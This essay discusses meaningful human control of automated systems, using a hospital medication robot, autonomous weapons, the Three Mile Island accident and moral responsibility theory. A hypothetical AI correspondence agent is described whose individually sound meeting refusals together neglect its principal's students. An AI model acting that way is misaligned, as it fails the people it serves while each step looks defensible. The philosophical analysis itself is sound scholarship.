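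Ten of the 27 students trusted the program to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same pictures with an explanation of each answer, three trusted the program and 25 mentioned snow. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. Still, the students were trained, and more than a third of them initially trusted the program even though the pictures included the two revealing cases.

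*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes how a program may sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information that got into the images by mistake. Such errors are hard to anticipate because the program often relies on features that match no concept people use.

A high score can hide the same fault in the hospital robot. Suppose that it arrives at a bedside with a dose 1,000 times, and that on 20 of these occasions there is a reason to withhold the dose. The robot releases all 980 doses that it should release. Of the 20 that it should withhold, it withholds 4 and releases 16. Its accuracy is

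(980 + 4) / 1,000 = 98.4 per cent,

but the rate at which it responds to a reason to withhold is

4 / 20 = 20 per cent.

A plain trolley with unlocked drawers would be right 98 per cent of the time, although it would never respond to a reason to withhold. The robot's sensors and software raise that figure by less than half a percentage point, because accuracy mostly reflects how rare the difficult cases are.

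Even the 20 per cent may overstate how well the robot tracks reasons. Perhaps it did the right thing in those four cases only because the wristband was smudged and the scanner failed, and it would have done the same if the order had been current. To find out, testers need pairs of cases that differ in one respect. They can send the robot to the same bed with the same drug twice, cancelling the order the second time, and see whether its behaviour changes. They should also change things that ought to make no difference, such as the ward or the time of day, and check that its behaviour stays the same. *CARE Drive* (2026) applies this idea to AI models that drive, by checking whether their decisions respond systematically to reasons that people have made explicit.

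Staged cases are also quicker to collect than natural ones. To be 95 per cent confident that the robot withholds at least 99 per cent of the doses it should, testers would need to observe no failures in about 300 independent cases with a reason to withhold. At a rate of 20 per 1,000 deliveries, collecting those cases naturally would take 15,000 deliveries and put real patients at risk. A hospital could instead stage 300 cancellations with dummy drugs and volunteers before the robot carried real medicine.

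### How much responsiveness is enough

Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. Recognition has to form an understandable pattern. Coates and Swenson give the example of a man who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but does not see a price of $1,001 or $5,000 as one, so he hasn't grasped why the price matters. For reaction, it is enough that the process would lead the person to act differently in at least one possible scenario where there is sufficient reason to do so.

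The philosopher Alfred Mele challenged this standard with the case of Fred, an agoraphobe who hasn't left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would go out if the house were on fire, so he meets the standard. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying in, though they would not blame him. They distinguish him from someone with a truly irresistible urge. They base this on their view that the ability to react is "all of a piece", so a process that can react to a fire can also react to a wedding.

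That view fails for machines, though it may be plausible for people. A robot that stops for a trolley may not be able to stop for a cancelled order, because the first requires a distance sensor and the second a link to the pharmacy's records. If one reaction in one scenario were enough, nearly every robot on the market would pass. Anyone applying the theory to machines needs a stricter standard and has to apply it to each kind of reason separately.

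Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask that a system respond to human reasons on a "sufficient" number of occasions, with the number depending on the context. They suggest that a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. But responding more often usually has a drawback, as a comparison of the trolley, the robot and a hypothetical, more cautious robot shows.

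| | Correct decisions out of 1,000 | Doses rightly withheld out of 20 | Doses needlessly withheld out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked trolley | 980 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot in the example | 984 | 4 | 0 |
| More cautious robot | 950 | 19 | 49 |

The cautious robot has the lowest accuracy but responds best to reasons to withhold medicine. It also needlessly delays medicine for 49 patients, which matters little if the medicine is a vitamin but a great deal if it has to arrive on time. How many needless delays are worth one avoided wrong dose is a moral judgment about patients that no measurement can settle, so it should not fall to the manufacturer's engineers by default. The 2018 account does not assign this judgment to anyone. The obvious candidates are the hospital and the regulator, which already make such judgments about drugs and staffing.

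Responsiveness can also be a matter of degree, with no single line between control and its absence. Ratti takes this view of control over machine learning in science. Coates and Swenson apply it to people, and measure how responsive a person is by how much circumstances would have to change before the person reacted. In their example, Marcia, who is depressed, fails to collect a friend from the airport, but she would have left her flat for a million dollars. Thomas fails to go because he is watching a favourite film. A much smaller reward would have got him to go, so he is more to blame. By the same measure, a robot that withholds a dose only when several warnings coincide is less responsive than one that reacts to a single warning.

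Many current systems are probabilistic, so the same input may produce different outputs. Nozick's conditionals describe what a method *would* do, so they seem to exclude a system that is right 97 times in 100. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that such systems can qualify if they are reliable enough for the purpose. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush went further and replaced the conditionals with conditional probabilities, as Arló-Costa describes in a review of Roush's book *Tracking Truth*. In the example, the robot withholds with probability 0.2 when there is a reason to withhold, and releases with probability 1 when there is no such reason.

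These figures are easy to work with, but they depend on the cases used to calculate them. In Ribeiro and colleagues' training images, every wolf appeared with snow and every husky without it, so a program that detected only snow would have scored perfectly on both probabilities.

### Which situations count

No system responds correctly in every conceivable situation. Baumann (2008) notes in *Is Knowledge Safe?* that Nozick's conditionals cover only close situations, meaning those that differ little from how things actually are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require more of their wolf detector, which must give the right answer in "a great variety" of settings, with snow and with green vegetation.

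Closeness can give odd results. Barrington imagines an official who orders a nuclear strike that wipes out a country and concludes that Frank, who lived there, is dead. Unknown to anyone, a person could survive by standing on their head, wrapped in tin foil, with a mouthful of tomato juice, humming the birthday song. Calling off the strike would change the fate of a whole country, so the smallest change that would leave Frank alive is one in which he happened to be doing all this. In that situation the official would still believe him dead, so on Nozick's theory the official doesn't know that Frank is dead.

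In a hospital, the smallest change that would make a dose harmful might be an allergy that neither the patient nor any doctor knows about. No robot or nurse could respond to that, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that nobody controls the medicine round. A workable test of control therefore needs to list the changes the system must respond to, such as cancelled orders, swapped wristbands and recorded allergies. The list should include rare events if they are serious and someone could detect them.

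Testers must also decide what to hold fixed. Barrington points out that Nozick gives no principled way to identify "the method". The grandmother might be using her eyesight, looking at her grandson, or watching him run about. On the ward, the process might be the robot's software alone, or the robot together with a pharmacist who rings the nurse after every cancellation. The software alone fails to track cancellations, but the robot and pharmacist together track them as long as someone answers the phone. Since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the operators in the system, they can count this larger process. The test must then include the phone call, and testers would have to repeat the test after a software update or a cut in night staff.

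AI agents that carry out long tasks make it harder to define a single case. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. They note that the stakes of each small action may be low while the cumulative consequences are severe. Five replies to a journalist might each disclose a harmless detail but together reveal an unpublished result. A test that changed one message at a time would miss this, so testers would have to vary the circumstances of the whole exchange.

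### Changing the surroundings instead of the machine

A system can meet the tracking condition through better sensors and software, or by being kept out of situations it can't handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an automated vehicle that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. If planners give such vehicles separate lanes, they can remain under meaningful human control without better sensors or software, because the situations in which they would fail to respond no longer occur.

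Hospitals already do something similar with patient wristbands. A robot that had to recognise patients by their faces would sometimes confuse two of them. It can read their wristbands instead, provided that staff put the right band on the right person. Miller objected that robots can respond only to physical stand-ins for what matters, but on a ward the institution can make a stand-in reliable and keep it reliable.

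However, a restriction has to remove the difficult situation itself, not just the sign of it. Suppose the hospital blocked changes to an order once the robot had left the pharmacy. The robot would never again deliver a cancelled dose, and its record would look perfect. But the drug would still react badly with the patient's other medicine, and the pharmacist who noticed could do nothing about it. A better restriction would be to let the robot carry only medicines for which a late change is very unlikely or would do little harm.

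Restrictions also need upkeep, since a pedestrian can climb a barrier and a hospital can start using its robot on a new ward. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses the term "moral operational design domain" for the conditions under which an automated system should track human reasons. When the system leaves that domain, control and responsibility should pass to people in an orderly way. This works only if something detects the departure and somebody is ready to take over.

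The method is weakest where other people are trying to defeat it. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that a weapon that started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. It would have to distinguish civilians from civilians apparently taking part in armed resistance, and an army can't identify its enemies by giving them wristbands.

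Even where separate lanes for automated vehicles work, they may take space from cyclists and pedestrians. A road authority that builds them therefore has to decide whose interests count before any vehicle uses them.

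## Whose reasons an institution's system should follow

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human moral reasons, but it does not specify which humans or which reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control even when it ignores its operator, if it responds well enough to someone else, such as its designers or the legislators who regulate it. They suggest that a self-driving car should obey every traffic law and some of the unwritten conventions between road users, but possibly not one driver's personal version of those conventions.

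The condition refers only to "relevant" reasons, and deciding which reasons are relevant requires a moral judgment. Two people could therefore watch the same hospital robot and disagree about whether it meets the condition, because one is thinking of the nurse's reasons and the other of the managers'.

### Near and distant reasons

In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed a scale for sorting reasons. They call a reason proximal if it is simple and close in time to the action, and distal if it is more complex and further away. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, quotes their example of a car that steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early, be rested the next day and do well at work. They give no exact definition of proximal or distal, and a reason's position on the scale is only relative to other reasons.

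A machine can follow every proximal reason and still fail to serve the plan behind them. Baum and colleagues describe a car that slows, merges and gives way whenever it should, but does not serve the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a car that brakes whenever someone presses the pedal responds to the wish to brake, but if the driver has stopped paying attention, it may not respond to their wish to get home safely.

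Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketched a procedure for resolving conflicts between reasons. The car rules out any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then acts on the most proximal reason left. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains this with the pair's example of Lucy, who wants to drive home herself. The car lets her until its sensors detect that she is not slowing down for an obstruction. It then takes over, because her wish to steer now conflicts with her more distal wish to be safe. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio left open which reasons a car should track, and expected reasonable people to disagree.

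### What moves people and what counts

Veluwenkamp objects that the items on this scale, such as intentions, plans and values, are not strictly reasons. The distinction matters to designers because people can form plans that conflict with their reasons, and a designer has to know which of the two the system should respond to.

He distinguishes two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what a person takes as a reason and acts on. Many philosophers think it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that really counts for or against an action. Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, which gives her a motivating reason. If it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it, and the bother of carrying it is a normative reason to leave it at home. People can also get the facts right but be wrong about what those facts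 count in favour of.

The distinction between motivating and normative reasons does not match the one between proximal and distal reasons. Lucy's wish to keep driving straight ahead and the obstruction in the road are both proximal reasons, but the wish is a motivating reason and the obstruction is a normative reason to brake. A distal motivating reason, such as a career plan, can be as mistaken as Lucy's wish.

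Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition should concern normative reasons, because it owes much of its plausibility to theories of responsibility that concern them. Someone with an irresistible addiction responds to motivating reasons, namely a desire for the drug and a belief that taking it will satisfy the desire, but cannot respond to the fact that stopping would lead to a better life. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, addicts and people under hypnosis would have it.

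Kozlovski doubts that following only normative reasons works for every machine. A car that did so could refuse to help its owner flatten a neighbour's flower bed, which seems sensible. But it could also refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino to bet a child's college fund, and it isn't obvious that a car should prevent that trip, even though the trip is a terrible idea.

Veluwenkamp could reply that the car should also respond to the normative reason to let adults make their own choices, including bad ones. The reply is fair, but somebody then has to decide how much a person's own wishes count. Kozlovski mentions a partial remedy, which is to specify in advance that the car should not consider some questions, such as whether a destination is wise.

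### If everyone has the same reasons

The normative reading leads to a further difficulty. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it depends on who someone is, and agent-neutral if it does not. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, the reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because the visit would produce happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and visiting a stranger who would enjoy it as much would be just as good. Classical utilitarians and many other consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

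Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

It follows that the account, as its supporters first defended it, is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

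To support the first premise, Veluwenkamp distinguishes the worry that nobody is responsible for a wrongful death caused by an autonomous weapon from the worry that somebody is but we cannot tell who. If we defined a weapon as under control whenever it minimises casualties, and it then killed someone unjustly, the definition would give us no way to find the person responsible. For the next premise, he quotes the account's supporters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wrote that identifying whose reasons a system follows helps determine who controls it, and according to a 2018 paper on convoys of automated trucks, drivers are fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions.

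The hospital robot illustrates the remaining premise. If a drug will harm a patient, a utilitarian thinks this gives the nurse a reason to stop the delivery, and gives the pharmacist, the manufacturer and a passing visitor the same reason. On this view, the robot responds to everyone's reasons if it keeps its drawer shut and to no one's if it opens it, so its behaviour can't show whose reasons in particular it follows.

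Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject a widely held family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to the person who has them, but they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Or they could give up the idea that tracking helps to identify who is responsible, and rely on the tracing condition alone for that. He finds this last option the most plausible. It means abandoning the attractive idea that a machine's responsiveness to someone's reasons could by itself connect that person to what the machine does, without any direct causal link.

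### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues try to keep that idea by appealing to roles. Their example is again the AI agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. She supervises students, works with collaborators, talks to journalists, belongs to an institution with a confidentiality policy and has a contract with a funder. Each role makes certain reasons binding on her. Perhaps everyone has some reason to care about education, but only she has the duty to mentor these students, because she is their supervisor. The AI agent should therefore follow agent-relative reasons, specifically hers.

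Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason: the slot is taken, the topic is peripheral, or she doesn't know the person asking. But students tend to ask at short notice, and their requests compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators, so most of the refusals go to students. Anyone checking the refusals one at a time would approve them all, but together they amount to neglect, which she would reject if she saw the pattern. The agent has followed her proximal reasons but failed to follow a distal reason that comes with her role.

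Roles can also conflict. A student may urgently need her on the day a report is due to the funder. Or she may hold a stricter view of confidentiality than her institution does, and must then decide which standard the agent should apply. Baum and colleagues point out that she may not realise she has made this choice until she looks at what the agent has done. They propose that she set out instructions and limits beforehand and revise them afterwards, but this depends on her noticing such choices.

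A utilitarian could accept much of this reply. Dividing work into roles is usually efficient, so it makes sense for one person to look after these students even if everyone has the same ultimate reasons. But then the division of labour identifies her as the responsible person. If a colleague took over her job, the agent would behave exactly the same, and the colleague would become responsible. This brings the reply closer to Veluwenkamp's preferred option than it first appears, since on both views an investigator has to find out who held which position.

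Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person who supervises one or more agents. It does not cover several people who share oversight, agents that negotiate with one another, or agents that work for an institution rather than a person. This excludes much of what happens in a hospital, where a robot belongs to the hospital and serves pharmacists, nurses and managers at once. Each of these people has reasons that come with a role, but that does not settle whose reasons the robot should follow when they conflict.

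### A conflict at the bedside

Suppose the robot reaches a patient at ten in the morning with a strong painkiller. The managers have set it to leave each bed after two minutes so that the round finishes on time. The nurse finds the patient unusually drowsy and wants to hold the dose for an hour. In this example, the law requires staff to keep the drug locked up, and two of them must sign if anyone removes it from the robot without giving it to the patient. The patient doesn't want the drug at all, because it makes conversation difficult and a daughter is visiting at noon.

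**Ranking by authority** would favour the managers, who are senior to the nurse. But authority in a hospital depends on the subject. Managers may decide when a round should finish, while clinical staff decide whether a dose is safe. The two-minute limit blurs this division. A nurse who doesn't take the dose in time loses it until the next round, and so is under pressure to make a clinical decision on the managers' timetable. Ranking by authority also gives the patient's refusal no weight, because the patient has no rank.

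**Ranking by law** settles more, including how staff store the drug and who signs for it. In many countries, a competent adult's refusal is also legally decisive. If this patient is too drowsy to decide, however, the law may require staff to consider the patient's interests instead. It is unlikely to specify how drowsy a patient must be before a nurse should wait an hour.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's procedure would also tend to put the law first, since laws are among the most distal reasons. But it would oddly rank the managers' plan for the morning above the patient's "no", because the plan is more distal and the refusal is about as proximal as a reason can be. A defender could rightly answer that a more distal principle, the right to decide what happens to one's own body, supports the refusal. However, the refusal would then prevail because the principle is important, and the scale measures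 only distance.

**Ranking by purpose** starts from Miller's view that institutions exist to provide collective goods. A hospital exists to care for patients, so speed matters only as far as it helps them. It does help those further along the corridor who are waiting for pain relief. The conflict between the nurse and the managers is therefore partly between one patient's safety and other patients' comfort, and a short delay for a drowsy patient will usually be worth it. The hospital's purpose is a poor guide to the refusal, though, because someone who thought only about health might press the patient to take the drug once the drowsiness had passed. The independent moral principles that Miller also recognises have to set the limit here.

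The best arrangement uses all three. The law and a competent patient's refusal set limits that nobody may breach to save time. Within those limits, the hospital's purpose determines which reasons count and roughly how much, and authority determines who decides when the answer is unclear. In this case, the drawer should stay shut. The nurse should be able to override the two-minute limit, or lock the dose away with a colleague's signature so that the robot can move on.

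Sometimes no ranking will produce an answer. Kozlovski discusses choices in which neither option is better but the two are not equally good, such as a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Deciding which of two patients should receive an organ can be such a choice, as can deciding how to deal with soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages, whom commanders have sometimes negotiated with and sometimes executed. A designer could give every consideration a numerical weight and calculate a winner, but Kozlovski thinks the result would be absurd because the precision would be invented. Some writers want systems to make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski replies that this could severely limit the systems' usefulness if the cases are common.

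The sensible course for an institution is to name a person who may choose and have the system follow that choice. This gives motivating reasons a limited role. When the normative reasons leave several options open, an authorised doctor's choice of one is itself a good reason for the system to act on it.

### People on the receiving end

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers among the people whose reasons a system might track. Patients are not among their examples, though the tracking condition allows for them. A robot can take account of a patient's interests by following the nurse, who has a duty to protect them. But the nurse in the example wants to give the drug later and the patient doesn't want it at all, so a robot that followed only the nurse would miss the patient's wish, which also matters.

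People also need a way to object after a decision is made. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes testing whether a person affected by a decision can see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy in publicly declared terms. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that a challenge becomes harder when a human makes the final decision on a machine's advice. The person challenging the decision must then also find out how the human used the advice, since people can misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one.

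Baum and colleagues hold that a student whom the secretary agent has cut off from supervision is entitled to an answer, even if the head of the group cannot reconstruct what the agent took into account. They add that people need recognised standing and the resources to use it, as well as good records. A student can complain to the university, but a drowsy patient may need a relative or an advocate to complain for them.

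### An unlawful attack under human control

People in the path of a weapon cannot refuse or appeal, and they depend on the law of armed conflict and on the soldiers who apply it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander whose autonomous weapon cannot comply with that law. She knows this but uses the weapon in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and she succeeds.

They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control. It does not respond to many of the moral reasons that apply, but it responds to *her* reasons and to the battlefield features she wants it to respond to. The tracing condition also holds, since she understands what the weapon can do and knows that others may blame her. She is plainly culpable, and it would be strange if she could escape blame by choosing a weapon that ignores civilians.

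This verdict fits badly with the normative reading of tracking. The weapon follows the commander's motivating reasons, which are bad ones. If tracking requires a response to normative reasons, the weapon fails that requirement and so is not under meaningful human control, even though the commander is as responsible as anyone could be. Appealing to her role doesn't help, because a commander's role includes a duty to obey the law of armed conflict.

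One way to reconcile the two is to ask only whether the commander and the weapon, taken together, could have responded to normative reasons. The weapon alone could not have spared the civilians, but the commander could have kept it in storage, and nothing prevented her from seeing why she should. The combined process could therefore respond to normative reasons when she decided to attack, although it may have lost that ability once the weapon was on its way. Veluwenkamp prefers to make responsibility depend on tracing alone, which is simpler and leads to the same conclusion about the commander.

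Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. On their account, a treaty that required only such control would permit this commander's weapon. But the law of armed conflict, which applies to her whatever weapon she uses, forbids the attack.

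## Tracing conduct back to a person who understands and answers for it

If Veluwenkamp is right that a system's responsiveness to reasons cannot show who is responsible for what it does, the tracing condition alone has to establish this. The condition comes from the second half of Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, which requires that the process behind an action be the person's own.

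### Ownership and earlier choices

On this theory, a process is a person's own if the person has taken responsibility for it. This means they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects, and they believe both things because the evidence supports them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, who knowingly chose a random method and has to answer for the result. Brainwashed people, by contrast, may respond very well to reasons, but the reasons belong to whoever brainwashed them.

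A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may be too incapacitated at that moment to respond to reasons. We still hold the driver responsible, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive and might cause a serious accident. Philosophers call it tracing when responsibility for an outcome leads back to an earlier choice that the person controlled. If a stranger had drugged the driver's tea, tracing would clear the driver and lead back to the stranger.

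In the standard case of tracing, the same person drank and then drove, but an institution needs a version that covers several people. The philosopher Frances Kamm discusses a case in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner for execution, and says that all the prisoners will die if Jim refuses. Jim chooses, but Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, who set up the choice. Similarly, managers who program a robot to leave each bed after two minutes are partly responsible for what a hurried nurse decides.

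In institutions, tracing must also cover machines that select their own actions. When a hospital robot gives a patient a cancelled drug, nobody on the ward has taken the drug from the drawer, so responsibility may have to be traced through the robot to the engineers who decided what it would check.

### One person, two kinds of understanding

The tracing condition requires that, among the people who design, program, operate or deploy a system, there is at least one who

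1. understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why with the example of a weapon whose programmers know its limits well. The programmers don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they have too little training or experience and overrate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse it, and people in the institution have all the necessary understanding between them. The weapon is still outside meaningful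 human control, because no one person both knows its limits and expects to answer for its use.

They want tracing to ensure that somebody is both able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as to find who is to blame after one. The programmers could have prevented harm but saw no reason to, and the commanders, who had a reason, did not know what to look for.

The same split can occur in the hospital. The engineers know that the robot ignores late cancellations and assume that the wards handle them. The ward manager accepts responsibility for the patients but believes that the robot checks every order at the bedside. One clear warning would be enough to give the ward manager the knowledge that this responsibility requires.

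The phrase "in a position to understand" causes a difficulty. The programmers could have worked out that people would blame them for keeping quiet about the weapon's limits. If that is enough, they meet both parts of the condition, and the weapon is under control after all. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a system may be outside meaningful human control if commanders do not *perceive* its actions as their own, however strict their legal duties. It helps to separate blame from control. A fair opportunity to understand should be enough for blame, since otherwise an engineer could escape blame by not caring. Control requires that somebody actually understands, because a warning can't prevent anything if nobody has read it.

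### Checking before the work begins

Van den Hoven had earlier considered the obligations of people who rely on an intelligent system, using the example of collision avoidance in airliners. These systems detect aircraft that are dangerously close and quickly coordinate evasive maneuvers. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, for instance when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding its system.

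A pilot who discovers in the last few seconds that the cockpit won't allow the right manoeuvre can do nothing about it. Van den Hoven therefore holds that pilots have a duty to check beforehand, in person or through an inspector, that the system will let them act as they should. Like a drunk driver, a pilot who could have checked and did not may be responsible for a collision even though it was unavoidable by the time it happened.

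No pilot can inspect everything, however. Pilots rely on engineers, mechanics, inspectors and office staff, and if a pilot makes a proper check but still cannot do their job, one of these people may be responsible. Designers also have a duty to build the system so that users can check without undue difficulty whether it will let them do their job. The maker of the hospital robot could provide a test mode in which a nurse cancels a dummy order and sees whether the drawer opens.

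Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area;
- whether it can comply with the law of armed conflict in that particular place;
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision than usual;
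- whether the general or the general's staff could switch it off immediately;
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over;
- how well its operators know the technology, the tactics and the laws of war.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because procedures require it. The items also call for different kinds of expertise. A lawyer can advise on the second and a software security specialist on the fifth, but few generals are trained in either field. In practice, the general can know only that competent people have looked into each question and what they concluded. This can count as understanding if the general knows enough to recognise a poor answer and has time to ask for a better one.

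### What an earlier choice could foresee

The drunk driver is an easy case because everyone knows that drinking makes driving dangerous. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that in many other cases where tracing seems to apply, the person lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires. Suppose a medical student trains herself to trust her first impressions so that she can work faster. Twenty years later she dismisses a patient's complaint by reflex, and the patient dies. Many people would blame her, even though she could not control the reflex at the time and had no idea as a student that this would happen.

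Vargas saw three ways to resolve the problem: philosophers can abandon tracing, refine their account of what a responsible person must know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *Truth About Tracing* that a case challenges tracing only if the person is responsible for the outcome, lacked control over it when they acted, and could not reasonably have foreseen it at any suitable earlier time. They argued that Vargas's cases do not meet the last condition if we describe the later conduct correctly. The student could have foreseen that her habit would one day make her miss something, even though she could not have foreseen this patient's death. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, thinks that this strategy may work for Vargas's own cases but that a larger problem remains.

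The reply works well for the hospital robot. Its engineers could easily have predicted that some cancelled order would reach a bedside, though not which patient would fall ill.

Tracing works less well for machines that adapt. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care home robot that helps residents to stand up and adjusts its pressure and speed to each of them. Its makers developed it with gerontologists and physical therapists. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. The makers could have foreseen this only under a very broad description, such as "the robot may hurt someone somehow". That is true of almost any machine, so it is little help in judging whether they did anything wrong.

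Porter therefore traces responsibility to the decision to delegate the task. On this view, those who delegated it remain responsible even if they later lose control or knowledge, much like the person who tossed the coin. The manager who puts the robot to work shares the decision with the people who designed, constrained and approved it for that work.

Porter also distinguishes between attributing a harm to people, which makes it appropriate to judge their conduct, and blaming them for it. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their purpose did not justify imposing the risk. The care home's manager may therefore owe Tom an answer without deserving blame. This seems right, although the manager still has the difficult task of showing that sparing staff heavy lifting, and whatever the residents gained, was worth the risk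 to Tom.

### When many people contribute

The tracing condition requires at least one suitable person, but many people usually contribute to what a machine does. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote about this "problem of many hands" in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), if a technician rapidly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, and the technician then gave another dose. So many programmers and executives were involved in developing the machine that it was hard to tell which of them were responsible.

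If one of those programmers had understood the fault and expected to answer for it, the tracing condition would formally have been met, even though a junior programmer may have no power to recall a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing needs people who are capable of preventing harm, yet the two parts of their condition require only understanding. An institution that applies the condition should also require the person to have the authority to act.

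Finding one person who meets the condition also does not excuse anyone else. If the programmer had warned the executives and they had kept selling the machine, they would be at least as much to blame as the programmer. The condition sets a minimum for control, and an investigator who stops at the first person who meets it will miss most of what went wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

Investigators and journalists may also trace a failure to the wrong person. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who bears the moral and legal responsibility when a highly automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

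One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's water supply. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup water could not get through because workers had left some valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

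No instrument showed the operators directly how much cooling water was left. They had to infer the amount from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission criticised the control room and the management, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators made matters worse, but points out that they acted on misleading information from a control room that other people had designed. The managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners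 to save time and money.

Elish argues that a moral crumple zone results from how people design and regulate a system, whereas an ordinary scapegoat is someone others pick out to blame. American aviation rules, for instance, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. If the autopilot worked as certified, only the pilot can have failed. She sees the same danger for the safety drivers of self-driving cars, one of whom faced possible criminal charges after a fatal crash in 2018.

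The technicians who operated the Therac-25 were not blamed this way. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish's evidence shows how operators can be blamed unfairly even when experts know the blame is misplaced, but it consists of a few famous accidents and mostly American news coverage of them, so it cannot show how often this happens.

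The tracing condition, properly applied, protects people like the operators at Three Mile Island, who were not in a position to understand what the plant was doing. But an institution can misuse it. A hospital could give a nurse a long manual and a form to sign that reads "I understand the robot's limits and accept responsibility for its use". The signature would seem to satisfy both parts of the condition. To find out whether it does, an investigator would have to ask whether the nurse had time to read the manual, whether the manual covered late cancellations, and what would have happened if the nurse had refused to sign.

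### Whether the institution itself can answer

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) takes the case from philosopher Philip Pettit and argues that the company itself should have borne responsibility.

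List claims that some organised groups are agents. Social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing goals and beliefs to them, which is a provisional reason to think they have some. Being an agent isn't enough for responsibility, since animals are agents too. List adds three conditions: the group must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control what it chooses. A company can meet the first condition through procedures such as those of an ethics committee.

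The members are responsible too, if they carried out the decision, authorised it or designed the organisation. But List denies that their shares must add up to full responsibility for the harm. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he defends the same view for organised groups in general and supports corporate criminal liability.

Part of the case for this view comes from formal results showing that a group can hold a belief that none of its members holds. Suppose a hospital committee will buy a robot if, for each of three requirements, a majority finds that the robot meets it.

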